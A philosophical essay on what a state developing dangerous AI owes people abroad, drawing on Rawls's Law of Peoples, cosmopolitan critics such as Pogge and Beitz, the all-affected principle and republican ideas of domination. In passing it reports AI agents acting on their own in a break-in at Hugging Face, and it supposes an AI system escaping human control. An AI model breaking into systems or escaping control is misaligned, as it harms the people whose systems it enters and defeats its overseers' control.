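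Human rights are less useful for deciding how much danger is too much. Nearly everyone agrees that a government may not kill innocent foreigners, but it is much harder to say whether exposing them to a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death violates their rights. A government that cites the medical benefits of AI can also appeal to human rights. The philosopher Henry Shue described such rights as guarantees against standard threats, and those threats change over time. If AI has become one, people may need a protection that older lists of rights did not spell out.

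Rawls said of his list that "other principles need to be added". In 2019 the philosopher Hyunseop Kim proposed one for climate change. Rawls's defence of borders gives one way to argue for such a principle. He compared a people's territory to property, which tends to deteriorate unless someone is responsible for it and bears the loss when it does. Each people should therefore look after its own land, and may not make up for neglecting it by conquering its neighbours or moving onto their land without their consent.

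Greenhouse gases break this link between responsibility and loss. A country that burns coal gets the electricity, but the warming affects every country, and Bangladesh can look after its coast perfectly and still lose land to the sea. Representatives who didn't know whether their people lived on a coalfield or a low coast would want a rule against causing such losses abroad.

Most of that argument carries over to AI, because a state that develops AI also bears only part of the loss it risks. AI is the easier case in one way, because very few governments can permit or stop the most advanced AI, so it is clear who has to explain the decision. Climate change comes from millions of factories, farms and cars, and each polluter can say that its own emissions make no difference.

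In other ways AI is harder than climate change, partly because peoples could not divide AI risk between them as they can divide carbon emissions. Scientists can estimate how much carbon dioxide the world can emit before it warms by a given amount, so peoples can divide that total, and a country that stays within its share has done its part. But one AI system that escapes human control might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a developer state that cancels half its dangerous projects may have achieved very little.

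The evidence of danger is also weaker for AI than for climate change, because scientists agree that emissions warm the planet but disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. If peoples strictly applied Rawls's limit on controversial science to AI, outsiders could not cite a high estimate of the danger, nor could the developer state cite a low one, so the state would have no way to show that its policy was safe enough. An added principle for AI would therefore have to specify how a people should act when experts disagree. It could require the developer state to test its systems, tell other peoples what it found, and explain why it went ahead.

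### Nuclear weapons and the argument from rivals

A developer state could borrow a different argument from Rawls. He thought liberal and decent peoples could ban nuclear weapons among themselves, since they have no reason to fight one another. But he wrote that as long as there are outlaw states, some nuclear weapons are necessary to keep those states at bay and to make sure they do not obtain and use such weapons. He left how best to do this to experts.

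An American official could similarly argue that if a government that wants to dominate its neighbours might build very powerful AI, peaceful peoples need at least one of their number to stay ahead of it. The official can offer this reason to other peoples because it concerns their safety as well as America's. A country that feared conquest by such a government might well prefer some risk of an AI accident in California.

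However, this argument works only if the AI helps to keep an outlaw state at bay. Rawls spoke of keeping "some" nuclear weapons for that purpose, which is much less than permission to build as many as possible. A system that protects power stations against cyberattack might qualify. The government would find it harder to explain why it needed to let a company release a riskier model to consumers.

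AI and nuclear weapons also cause harm in different ways. Accidents aside, a warhead does nothing until someone decides to use it, but an AI agent can act on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in the break-in at Hugging Face. A government that builds powerful AI to protect other peoples could therefore cause the disaster it was trying to prevent, without deciding to use the system against anyone. Nuclear accidents also endanger outsiders, so the difference is partly one of degree.

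Rawls reserved the term "outlaw state" for states that make war for gain or violate human rights, so a state is not an outlaw merely because it is a rival. Someone has to decide which states meet that definition. If Washington and Beijing could each decide for itself, each could call the other an outlaw and race ahead with AI, and everyone else would bear the risk from both. Representatives who didn't know whether they spoke for a developer state would not want developers to judge their own cases. Rawls hoped that well-ordered peoples would form a shared view of outlaw regimes in a common forum, perhaps within the United Nations, and a developer state could bring its evidence against a rival there.

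Rawls was much stricter about using weapons than about keeping them. He allowed a people to attack enemy civilians, whom it must normally spare, only in a "supreme emergency". He thought Britain could arguably bomb German cities while it stood alone against the Nazis, because a German victory would have been a disaster for civilised life everywhere and Britain had no other way to resist. Even then, Britain had to be sure that the bombing would do substantial good. He dated the emergency from the fall of France in June 1940, and the latest end he considered was the German surrender at Stalingrad in February 1943. He therefore thought it was over when Dresden was bombed in 1945, and he held that the United States never faced such an emergency in its war with Japan.

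Running an AI risk is not as bad as bombing civilians on purpose, so a developer state would not have to meet this standard in full. But Rawls could say roughly when the emergency he described ended. Officials who cite a rival to justify AI risks should likewise be able to say what would have to change for them to slow down. If no change would lead them to slow down, they are describing a permanent policy, and other peoples should judge it as one.

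Rawls gave two further reasons to be careful with arguments of this kind. First, reasoning about what will win a war "justifies too much, too quickly". The bombing of civilians had become normal by 1945, and he thought nobody would have listened to a lecture on just war by then, so a country has to settle its principles before the crisis. Second, he wrote that the United States cited national security when it overturned elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran, though monopolistic and oligarchic interests were behind the operations. The companies that build the most advanced AI also stand to profit from it, so outsiders have good reason to check whether commercial interests are behind a claim about security.

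### Whether peoples would keep to the terms

Fair principles do little for outsiders if strong countries follow them only when it suits them. Rawls called such an arrangement a modus vivendi, a peace that rests on a balance of forces and may end when the balance shifts. He thought the Society of Peoples could move beyond this, as religious toleration did when it grew from a truce between hostile faiths into a principle their followers believed in. He expected that peoples who saw one another keep to the Law of Peoples for long enough would come to trust one another and value the law for its own sake.

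Rawls's main evidence was that firmly established liberal democracies had not fought one another since 1800. This impressive record concerns only war. Democracies that would never invade each other have kept warming each other's climate, which suggests that a people can be peaceful and still careless about the dangers it creates for others.

McKittrick-Sweitzer (2019), in *The Instability of The Law of Peoples and a Suggested Remedy*, argued that Rawls's scheme could turn into the balance of power he wanted to avoid. In one example, an imaginary country called Haplessburg lacks natural resources and joins an arrangement with stronger countries to get them. It becomes more dependent over time, until leaving would do it too much harm and it has to accept whatever terms the others set. A country whose hospitals and banks ran on another country's AI could end up in a similar position. It would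 then find it hard to complain about the risks the supplier was running.

McKittrick-Sweitzer also drew on a problem that the philosopher Thomas Pogge described. If a country can't be confident that others will follow a rule, it loses its reason to accept the rule's burdens. Rawls said that peoples should keep their treaties, but he did not say what should happen to peoples that break them.

The problem is serious for AI. If two developer states agreed to stop training models above a certain size, but neither could see inside the other's data centres, each might go on training because it suspected that the other had. They could even cite Rawls's account as an excuse, since it requires a people to honour fair terms only when it has some assurance that others will. A duty to explain is easier to keep in these conditions. If Beijing stays silent, Washington can still tell other peoples why it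 thinks the risk is acceptable, and it loses little by doing so unless it reveals details that might help a rival.

Another of McKittrick-Sweitzer's examples is an "aggressive state", which respects human rights but threatens to invade a neighbour unless the neighbour hands over its resources for nothing. Rawls wrote that a government that honours human rights is safe from forceful intervention, so it seems that nobody may act against the aggressive state until it attacks. This is not quite fair to Rawls, who in a note allowed liberal peoples to go to war against a state that presses them to accept terms no self-respecting liberal people could accept. He also counted states with expansionist policies as outlaws.

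The objection is stronger against a state that threatens nobody. A state developing AI could honour human rights at home, want no one's territory, and still risk killing everyone. It would meet Rawls's condition for being left alone. Rawls counted economic and diplomatic sanctions as forceful intervention, so as his text stands, other peoples could not even restrict trade with this state to make it more careful. They could do so only if exposing foreigners to such a danger violated human rights, or if peoples added a principle against it.

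McKittrick-Sweitzer proposed two repairs to Rawls's view. Peoples could sanction, or in grave cases use force against, a state that imposes unjust inequalities on others. This would do little for Liberia, which can't put much pressure on the United States, and attacking a nuclear-armed state that develops AI could itself cause a catastrophe.

The other repair would open global public reason to all reasonable citizens, including those whose states do not belong to the Society of Peoples. Someone living under a dictatorship could then object to an American AI policy herself, instead of relying on a government that does not represent her. But if officials owe her reasons as an individual, it is harder to justify Rawls's view that they owe reasons to peoples instead, a view cosmopolitans reject.

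## The cosmopolitan view that reasons are owed to every person

In a hypothetical case, a general rules a country of ten million people. American officials explain to him why they are letting a company build an AI system with a small chance of causing a catastrophe, and they offer his government cheap use of the system. He is satisfied with the explanation and signs an agreement accepting the risk. He has never held an election, and his newspapers do not mention the agreement.

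Cosmopolitans think that the American government still owes those ten million people a reason. In their view, a reason that satisfies a government is not enough unless it could also satisfy the people who might die. Rawls's answer depends on what kind of government the general runs.

### A government that accepts the risk for people it does not represent

Rawls would agree with the cosmopolitans that the general cannot sign for his people if he tortures his critics. The philosopher Samuel Freeman, who edited Rawls's collected papers, explains in his book *Rawls* (2007) that a government loses its right to represent its people when it consistently violates their human rights. But Rawls gave these people no other representative. *The Dilemma of Realistic Utopia* (Yusheng Tan, 2024) reports the philosopher Thomas Pogge's objection that people whose societies are neither liberal nor decent have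 nobody to represent their interests in Rawls's international original position.

Kazanistan, Rawls's imaginary decent country, is a harder case, because he thought its government does speak for its people. Suppose the body that represents a religious minority there objects to the American system. The rulers listen, explain themselves, and accept the risk anyway, because the system will strengthen the army and the hospitals in the capital.

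Everyone may have behaved properly by Rawls's standards. American officials gave their reasons to a people, and its government replied as its institutions prescribe. A woman from the minority can still complain that nobody has given her a reason that treats her as the equal of those who will benefit. Her government doesn't claim that she is their equal, and Rawls did not require it to make that claim.

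The gap is much narrower in a democracy. If Canada's government accepts the American explanation, it has to defend that decision in parliament and to voters, who can remove the government. The cosmopolitan objection is strongest where the government that hears the reasons does not answer to the people at risk.

### Why the delegates should represent persons

Pogge (1994), in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, used Rawls's own theory to argue that delegates who choose the rules between societies should represent persons. He was answering a 1993 lecture that Rawls later expanded into *The Law of Peoples*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

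1. In Rawls's theory of justice for one society, people behind the veil of ignorance choose just institutions in order to protect their interests as individuals.
2. Suppose they also know that their society is one of many, and that a delegate will later help to choose the rules between societies.
3. They will want her to protect just institutions at home, but only because those institutions protect individuals.
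4. They will therefore tell her to seek whatever international rules serve those individuals best, including in ways that have nothing to do with institutions at home.
5. She will then be representing persons, and their society only as a means to their good.

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls counted the safety and well-being of citizens among a people's interests, which partly answers this objection. A delegate for peoples and a delegate for persons would both regard AI killing everyone as the worst possible outcome, but they could disagree about smaller disasters. Suppose one AI policy carries a risk of destroying Iceland, which has about 400,000 people, and another carries the same risk of a pandemic that would kill ten million people spread over a hundred countries. A delegate for persons would fear the pandemic more, since it would kill 25 times as many. A delegate for peoples has some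 reason to fear the loss of Iceland more, because it would end the existence of a people and the pandemic would not.

Pogge (2004) put the contrast more starkly in a later article, *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*. He wrote that Rawls's domestic theory gives weight only to the interests of individuals, while his international theory gives those interests no weight at all. This is too harsh, given what Rawls wrote about the safety of citizens. But the international theory does count a citizen's death only as a loss to her people.

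Treating a people as a unit can also hide who within it bears a risk. Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, argues that researchers should ask who bears the risk of global catastrophes in general, and uses climate change as the main example. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest tenth of the world's population produced 52 percent of carbon emissions and the poorest half produced 7 percent. During wildfires in California, private firefighters protected the homes of the very rich, while prison inmates made up part of the public force. A pandemic designed with the help of AI would probably also kill more of the people who could not afford to stay at home. Ministers who could afford to stay at home might find the risk easier to accept than their citizens would.

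Foreign money can make this worse. Pogge pointed out that firms from rich countries bribe or pressure politicians in poor ones to accept hazardous waste and dangerous factories. The general's agreement is much like these deals, since he gets cheap AI and his subjects get the risk. So when the state creating a risk has paid for a government's acceptance, that acceptance is weaker evidence that the government's people could accept the risk.

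Charles Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, traced the disagreement between Rawls and cosmopolitans to Rawls's tendency to treat a society as a moral agent in its own right, with its own interests and the capacity to take responsibility over time. He considered Rawls's theory a powerful challenge to cosmopolitans because it supports some of their policies from more conservative premises. But he suspected that the two views differ more than Rawls suggested, especially on human rights and on how much rich countries owe poor ones.

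If societies are agents, it is easier to see how a government's acceptance of an AI risk could bind its citizens. A climber who accepts the risk of a fall can't complain if she falls. If a country is an agent in the same way, it can accept an AI risk for itself, and its citizens can't complain either if they are harmed.

Kok-Chor Tan (2001), in *Critical Notice*, reports a better comparison from Beitz, that citizens who suffer from their government's bad choices are like children who suffer from their parents' bad choices. If a father takes money to let a firm store explosives in the cellar, his consent does not make the arrangement acceptable to his daughter. Many citizens also have no say in their government's policies, some of which were adopted before they were born. Tan adds that Rawls sets firm limits on what collective decisions may do to individuals within a society, but seems to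 set no similar limits between societies.

### Rules for a more connected world

Allen Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, thought it reasonable to imagine representatives of peoples choosing the rules, but objected to what Rawls had them assume about the world. He called the results rules for a "vanished Westphalian world", after the 1648 peace treaties commonly associated with a system of separate sovereign states. The actual world has a global basic structure, a set of institutions that connects societies and needs its own principles of justice. The population of a state is also often not a people in Rawls's sense. Representatives who knew both facts would want two kinds of principles that Rawls's list lacks, for sharing wealth between countries and for dealing with conflicts between groups within a state.

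AI makes societies more connected. A hospital in Nairobi may depend on a model that an American company trained on Taiwanese chips, and a fault in the model could affect the hospital within minutes. Representatives who knew this would want a rule about dangers that spread through systems many countries share.

A Rawlsian could accept such a rule without giving up representation by peoples, so Buchanan demands a smaller change to Rawls's theory than Pogge does. Buchanan's point about divided populations is more troubling for Rawls, because if one ethnic group controls a state and its government accepts an AI risk, the government may be speaking only for that group.

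In *Rawlsian Global Justice* (2000), Andrew Kuper proposed replacing the Law of Peoples with a law of persons. He argued that people disagree about religion and morality within societies as well as between them, so nobody should assume that the subjects of a hierarchical government share its beliefs. A representative of individuals who doesn't know whether she speaks for a ruler of Kazanistan or a dissenter there has good reason to insist that foreign officials owe reasons to the dissenter too. On this view, the woman from Kazanistan's minority would have her own complaint against the American government, whatever her rulers had signed.

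### Toleration when everyone shares the risk

Rawls chose representatives of peoples, rather than of persons, partly out of toleration. Decent peoples do not accept that all persons are free and equal, and he thought that international rules based on this idea would fail to respect those peoples.

Tan replied that liberals tolerate religions and philosophies that are not liberal, but not political arrangements that conflict with liberalism. A liberal democracy lets a Catholic believe that bishops have authority from God, for example, but it doesn't let the bishops run the country. Tan argued that a liberal theory of international relations should likewise be willing to criticise hierarchical governments. Pogge (2001), in *Rawls on International Justice*, similarly asked why Rawls denies citizens at home who are not liberals the accommodation he gives decent societies abroad.

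In his 1994 article, Pogge distinguished between tolerating different ways of life and giving up the rules that protect everyone. A Catholic and an atheist can be neighbours, but their country cannot be organised both as a liberal state and like the Catholic Church. Similarly, a liberal world can contain both religious and secular states, but it can have only one set of international rules. Pogge concluded that liberals should leave room for non-liberal countries and still argue for international rules that treat every person as an equal.

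AI risk fits this argument very well. Kazanistan and Canada can have different rules about who holds high office, but neither can choose its own level of AI risk, just as Kenya can't with its ban. If each government decides for itself, a state that develops AI in practice decides for Kazanistan too, even though the arrangement looks tolerant.

Toleration is also a weak objection to giving people reasons. A duty to explain AI policy to every person at risk falls on the developer state and does not require Kazanistan to change its constitution. The American government could publish its reasons in the languages of the people affected, and rely only on reasons that women and minorities in Kazanistan could accept as equals. Toleration would be a much stronger objection if the American government refused to recognize Kazanistan's acceptance unless Kazanistan first held a referendum.

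### Weighing lives without assuming they are equal

Jeremy Williams (2017), in *War and Global Public Reason*, objects that global public reason rules out appeals to the equal worth of all persons. Officials may use only reasons that liberal and decent peoples share, and decent peoples need not believe that persons are equal. Kazanistan must protect everyone's basic rights to an adequate degree, but on Williams's reading it could still punish the murder of a Muslim more severely than the murder of a Christian. An official who appeals to equal worth therefore breaks the rules of global public reason just as much as one who quotes scripture.

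Williams showed how this affects judgments of proportionality in war. An attack is disproportionate if it does too much harm to innocent people for the good it achieves. In his example, a liberal country is defending itself against an outlaw state. An air raid would save many of the liberal country's civilians and unintentionally kill fewer of the enemy's, so it is proportionate if every life counts the same. But a decent country believes that the liberal country's civilians are worth less because they do not follow the true religion, so it judges the raid disproportionate.

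The decent country can't make this objection in global public reason, because the objection rests on a religious doctrine. The liberal country can't reply that all lives count equally either. But judging whether the raid is proportionate requires deciding how much the lives on each side are worth. Williams concluded that global public reason does not settle the question.

Williams thought that representatives of decent peoples in the second original position could not agree to count lives equally, though a Rawlsian might hope they would. They want to preserve their people's doctrine but don't know what it teaches about the worth of persons, so by agreeing they might give up part of it. Replying that security matters more to them doesn't help, because Rawls held that a people's doctrine also shapes its interest in protecting its members.

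Williams then considered five ways to settle a question when shared reasons run out, which the philosopher Micah Schwartzman had proposed for politics within one country:

- **Waiting** for more reasons is no use, because no further shared reasons will appear.
- **Deferring to someone wiser** fails for the same reason, since nobody has shared reasons that the others lack.
- **Compromise** between two views of human worth would produce conclusions that both sides found repugnant.
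- **A vote** would let the majority impose its doctrine on the minority.
- **A lottery** would give an answer, but no government would feel chastened by a condemnation that others had chosen by drawing straws.

Deciding whether to run an AI risk also means comparing harm to some people with benefits to others, so the same problem seems to arise. Its extent depends on who gets the benefits. Suppose an AI programme's medical discoveries would save three million lives, but the programme adds a 1-in-2,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, an expected loss of four million lives. Now compare someone who counts everyone equally with someone who counts each of their religion's two billion followers as two people.

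| | Everyone counts equally | Believers count double |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 4 million | 5 million |
| Benefit if the people saved are spread evenly over the world | 3 million | 3.75 million |
| Benefit if the people saved are all believers | 3 million | 6 million |

If the medicines save people everywhere, the egalitarian and the religious official both reject the programme, because the benefit is three-quarters of the expected loss however they weigh people. If the medicines save only believers, the religious official approves the programme and the egalitarian still rejects it. Unequal weights therefore don't affect the decision when the benefits are spread in the same way as the risk. In that case, officials could judge an AI policy without settling whether persons are equal. But AI's benefits are unlikely to be spread that way, so Williams's problem will often remain.

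The problem is still smaller than in war. The enemy civilians Williams discusses belonged to an outlaw state, whereas many of the populations at risk from AI belong to peoples that Rawls regarded as equals. An American official would find it hard to argue before such equals that Liberian lives matter less than American ones, but could remain silent on whether women or unbelievers in those countries matter as much as everyone else.

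Human extinction would also end every doctrine along with its followers. Representatives of decent peoples could see it as a disaster, and demand precautions that require almost no sacrifice, without knowing whose life counts for more. But they could not judge a developer state's claim that the lives AI saved were worth the danger.

Williams's second objection concerned individuals who act on their own. Rawls addressed his principles to peoples. Suppose a government fights lawfully and takes every precaution, but some of its soldiers massacre civilians. Officials from other countries could support putting the soldiers on trial to protect the interests of peoples, but they could not say in global public reason that the soldiers had wronged their victims. A similar problem would arise if an engineer hid a failed safety test from a careful government. Other peoples could ask the government to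 explain how it missed the result, but they would have no shared way to say that the engineer had wronged the people she endangered.

### What Rawls's defenders can answer

Freeman defends Rawls by arguing that people owe more to members of their own society. People would be poorer without foreign trade, but without a society they would have no property, science or even language, and could not develop into persons who reason and make plans. Their society also enforces its rules on them, while relations between societies are normally voluntary and extend only as far as their treaties. On this view, a theory that requires people to ignore these differences rests on a misunderstanding of what justice is for.

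Pogge wanted a tax on natural resources that would raise up to 1 percent of the world's output to help the poorest people. At the time, a charge of two dollars on each barrel of oil would have raised about a sixth of the money. Freeman repeats Rawls's reply, which is a serious answer to Pogge's proposals about wealth. Rawls imagines two countries that start out equally rich, one of which builds factories while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Once the first has become richer, he argues, it would be unfair to tax it for the benefit of a country whose citizens freely chose to have less.

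But the pastoral country didn't choose the risk that its neighbour's AI poses to its citizens. It signed no treaty accepting that risk, and it can't escape it by giving up trade. Freeman's two main points, that relations between societies are voluntary and that countries should live with the results of their own choices, therefore don't apply to a risk that one country imposes on another. Since Rawls's list is open to additions, a Rawlsian could add a principle about such risks and still reject a permanent global tax.

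It also matters whether a country is giving help or meeting an obligation. Tan drew on an argument by Brian Barry that a donor may attach conditions to a gift, but not to something that already belongs to the recipient. If the American government paid for disease monitoring in Liberia as aid, it could ask for Liberia's vote at the UN in return, but not if it owed Liberians that protection because its own policy endangered them.

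Rawlsians can better respond about risk by appealing to self-government. Freeman (2006), in *The law of peoples, social cooperation, human rights, and distributive justice*, argues that Rawls valued the independence of peoples for the sake of individuals, who can be free and equal citizens only if their society can decide its own future. Freeman therefore concludes that liberal peoples should not impose their own liberties on a decent people that respects human rights. Outside pressure also rarely produces stable democracies. This gives the American government a good reason not to punish Kazanistan for failing to consult its citizens democratically about AI.

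But self-government also supports a claim against the developer state, since a people cannot decide its own future if another country is free to gamble with its survival. Rawlsians can more fairly object to officials bypassing a government to address its citizens. If American diplomats told Kazanistan's minority that its rulers had betrayed it, the rulers could reasonably call this interference. Publishing the same reasons for everyone is much less intrusive. Some governments would still object and try to censor those reasons, but people who might be killed have a stronger claim to hear them than their rulers have to withhold them.

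Leif Wenar, another of Rawls's defenders, accepted a drawback of the theory, which Williams quotes him as saying "cannot show any direct concern for individuals". Wenar wrote that under the theory, when one people helps another through a famine, it is as if the starving were cells in a body that needed medical treatment. He still thought the drawback worth accepting, because countries share well-established ideas about how they should treat one another but have no robust shared culture about what citizens of different countries owe each other. He also thought that peace comes before the distribution of wealth, and that without a world state, principles for keeping the peace must give states the leading role. David Reidy also defended Rawls in *Rawls on International Justice* (2004), arguing that Rawls's position is less vulnerable to the usual criticisms when fully stated.

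Wenar's argument about peace and security applies to AI more directly than an argument about wealth does. Governments license companies, inspect data centres and sign treaties, so most rules about AI risk will have to bind governments. But a rule can bind governments for the sake of individuals, as when a treaty against poisoning a shared river binds the states along it to protect the people who drink the water. Williams adds that traditional thinking about war holds individual soldiers responsible for what they do, so the ideas countries share are less exclusively about states than Wenar suggested.

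Rawls's earlier work offers a way to accept the cosmopolitan claim about reasons without the cosmopolitan claim about wealth. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that individuals have some duties to one another whether or not they share institutions. One of these is mutual respect, which includes being prepared to give reasons for actions that materially affect others' interests. Freeman confirms that individuals owe these duties to everyone. If officials still have these duties when they act for their state, an American official who approves a dangerous AI system owes reasons to the woman from Kazanistan's minority, even if her government has already said yes.

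## The view that outsiders are owed a say as well as reasons

Suppose the American government does everything the cosmopolitans ask. It publishes its reasons for allowing a risky AI system, and the woman from Kazanistan's minority reads them in her own language. The officials who wrote them treated her as an equal, but she notices they wrongly assumed that an engineered pathogen would spread slowly in cities as crowded as hers. She writes to Washington to point this out. Nobody there has to reply, and the company releases the system a week later.

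Some philosophers think she still has a complaint, because she had no influence on a decision that could kill her. One group argues from democracy that people should share in making the decisions that affect them. Another argues from the republican idea that nobody should live at someone else's mercy, however considerate that person may be. (Republicanism in this sense has nothing to do with the American party.)

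### From the people affected to nearly everyone

The political theorists Fung and Gray describe people who feel they should have a say in a decision because it affects them profoundly, but who have no democratic way to influence it because democracies are organised by territory. The all-affected principle would give them a say, since it holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have one.

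In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Lagerspetz (2015) explains that the principle became popular as the solution to a puzzle. Democracy is rule by the people, but a vote can't settle who the people are, because we would first need to know who may take part in it, and a further vote on that would raise the same question. The all-affected principle avoids this regress by making the right to vote depend on what a person has at stake.

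Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, defended the principle and followed it much further than most of its supporters had. A national fishing quota binds only that country's boats, he pointed out, but it affects every boat that fishes the same waters. He therefore thought affected interests a better basis for a vote than being bound by the law. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

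1. We might give a vote to the people whom a decision actually affects. But who they are can depend on what they decide. If building a road would change only Ann's life and not building it would change only Bob's, we can't tell which of them may vote until the vote is over.
2. We should therefore include everyone whom any possible outcome would affect, compared with leaving things as they are. Ann and Bob both get a vote.
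3. Someone also has to decide which options are on the ballot, and almost anyone could gain or lose from something that might be put there. A town in Ohio that is choosing between two designs for a swimming pool could have sent the money to a clinic in Liberia.
4. So, in principle, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

Goodin accepted the conclusion that we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world", but admitted that this was impractical. As a second best, he suggested international law that would compensate people harmed by other countries' decisions. Compensation may work for harm to fisheries, but it would not work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to compensate.

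Lagerspetz thinks Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it defeats the purpose of the principle because it draws no boundaries between electorates, which is what people wanted the principle for. It also gives no guidance on what to do when a world vote is impossible. The next largest group shouldn't automatically decide instead, because whatever made the world vote a bad idea may count against that group as well. For example, a vote of governments in the UN is not obviously closer to the ideal than a vote of Americans if many of those governments don't answer to their people.

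### Why AI catastrophe is an easier case

The usual objection to the all-affected principle is that it includes too many people. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects only a thousand people. If a million others may vote on it too, the thousand no longer govern themselves. Goodin had argued that people with nothing at stake would vote at random, so their votes would cancel out and the thousand would still decide. Lagerspetz answers that people also vote out of prejudice or disapproval of how their neighbours live.

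Lagerspetz has the stronger argument here, but his example doesn't carry over to an AI catastrophe, where there is no group of a million people with nothing at stake. If a system could kill everyone, the affected group is everyone, whether the developer state permits the system or forbids it. This also removes the difficulty about Ann and Bob. Someone who wants outsiders to have a say on catastrophic AI risk therefore doesn't have to accept that Liberians may vote on swimming pools in Ohio.

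This requires counting exposure to a risk as an effect. Lagerspetz gives a say to people whose interests a decision is "likely" to affect significantly, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of death does not make death likely. But he notes that the danger from nuclear reactors is one of the standard examples in this literature. A family living beside a badly run reactor has an interest in how its operators run it, whether or not the core ever melts.

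The argument applies only to decisions that carry a catastrophic risk, so it gives outsiders no say over whether American schools use chatbots. Lagerspetz also restricts the principle to competent adults who can act politically now. This excludes people not yet born and children, who are more than a quarter of the people an extinction would kill. A government might appoint someone to speak for them, but Lagerspetz does not count that as participation, since they can't choose or dismiss their spokesman. A developer state does not owe a six-year-old in Monrovia a vote, so giving outsiders a say cannot simply replace the duty to have reasons that she could accept when she is older.

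It is also unclear whether everyone should have an equal say. If people get a say because of their interests, as Lagerspetz observes, those with more at stake seem to have a claim to more of it. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss several ways of weighting votes, including one that gives a person more weight the more a decision affects her compared with others. The weights would be nearly equal if only the danger of extinction counted, since each person stands to lose a life, but they would differ much more if the benefits counted too. An engineer in California with shares in an AI company has a lot to gain from fast development, and so does a patient in Lagos whose disease AI might help to cure.

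### People whom a law binds

Many democrats prefer the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people a government's laws bind. Lagerspetz notes that it is more closely tied to the history of the vote. During the French Revolution, the feminist Olympe de Gouges argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. The principle also has a practical advantage, because we can usually tell in advance whom a law will bind.

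American AI law does not bind a farmer in Kenya, so on this principle he seems to have no claim to a say in it. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that states increasingly write laws that apply to foreigners abroad. They have long claimed a right to prosecute anyone, anywhere, who counterfeits their currency, and many now claim the same for terrorism. If Congress made it a crime for anyone in the world to steal an American AI model, the farmer would be subject to that law and could claim a say in it. But his claim would cover only the law on theft, and not the decision to let a company build the model, which is what endangers him.

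The people bound by a law and the people endangered by it are not always the same. Lagerspetz, an academic in Finland with little property, remarks that some of his country's laws impose duties he is in no position to obey or disobey. The all-subjected principle gives him a say in those laws, but it gives the farmer no say in a law that might kill him. This is hard to defend if the purpose of a vote is to protect people's interests. A supporter of the principle can reply that votes have a different purpose. A state claims the obedience of its subjects, so they should be able to see its commands as their own, whereas nobody is commanding the farmer. Nagel and Blake made similar points about the special claims of citizens. The reply explains why citizens have one good claim to a say, but it doesn't show that there are no other good claims.

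### What the dispute about borders shows

Even if democrats may restrict the vote to people whom the state coerces, they may have to include foreigners whom it coerces at its borders. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) started from Blake's premise that coercion requires a justification. He argued that a democratic state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces. Border controls, with their fences, police dogs and deportations, coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so the state must justify those controls to both. Citizens can't avoid this by saying that the people have decided to close the border, because the border is what separates "the people" from everyone else.

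Abizadeh distinguished two kinds of justification. A liberal justification must take account of people's interests as free and equal agents, and officials can work it out without asking them. The woman who wrote to Washington had received this kind. A democratic justification requires that people can take part in making the decision, so the laws of an enlightened autocrat might have a liberal justification but not a democratic one.

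Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, replied that border controls merely prevent people from doing one thing, which need not undermine their autonomy and so doesn't entitle them to a say in those controls. If Jane tells Peter that she won't come to dinner if he picks a certain Thai restaurant, she rules out one option but doesn't coerce him. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, answered that states enforce their borders with threats of force. If Jane threatens to kill or imprison Peter for eating at that restaurant, she coerces him, even if he is free to eat at many others. Abizadeh added that laws against murder also merely prevent people from doing one thing, yet nobody thinks a democracy could exempt those laws from democratic control.

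In *Selecting Immigrants*, Miller (2015) holds that there is no human right to immigrate and that states may choose whom to admit according to their own goals. Yet he also thinks that everyone deserves equal moral consideration, and that a state that turns an applicant away without relevant reasons treats her as though she had no moral significance. He compares her to a job applicant, who has no right to the job but does have a right to a fair procedure and to hear why she didn't get it. Abizadeh and Miller disagree about whether foreigners should have a vote, but they agree that a state's duty to give reasons extends beyond its citizens.

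Unlike Miller's applicant, the Kenyan farmer has not asked the state in question, the United States, for anything, but this hardly weakens his claim to reasons. He may lose his life in a catastrophe he did nothing to invite, whereas the applicant may lose the chance of a higher wage. If respect requires giving the applicant reasons, it is hard to see why it would not require giving them to the farmer.

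The dispute gives less support to the farmer's claim to a say. Abizadeh's argument doesn't directly apply to him, because exposing him to danger isn't coercion, just as a neighbour who stores explosives doesn't coerce anyone. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues against Abizadeh that coercion needs democratic approval only from people who are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. Outsiders bear AI risk involuntarily and indefinitely too, since they never agreed to it and can't move anywhere to avoid it. This suggests that what makes some coercion so objectionable might also be present when people are endangered without being coerced.

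Abizadeh gave the example of a happy servant whose enlightened master leaves her plenty of good options. She has no wish to leave, but he would beat her if she tried. Abizadeh thought that she lacks independence even if her master never touches her, and noted that the republican philosopher Philip Pettit had a very similar idea.

### Living at another's mercy

Pettit calls the servant's condition domination. A person is dominated, in his sense, when someone else can interfere with her at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may live more comfortably than many free people, but she has to hope he stays kind, and she has reason to keep him in a good mood.

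In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit applied this idea to relations between countries. He assumed that states would continue to exist, and wanted peoples with representative governments to ensure that none of them dominated another and to help other peoples get such governments. Pettit's *The globalized republican ideal* (2016) includes international agencies and multinational corporations, as well as states, among the possible dominators.

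In *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm argued that imposing a risk on someone can wrong her even if the harm never happens, because it can be a way of dominating her. Moral philosophers find it hard to explain what is wrong with imposing a risk when no harm results. If the dam stands for a century, the townspeople have suffered no identifiable loss. On Maheshwari and Nyholm's view, they may still have spent that century under the power of people upstream who could raise the water whenever they liked.

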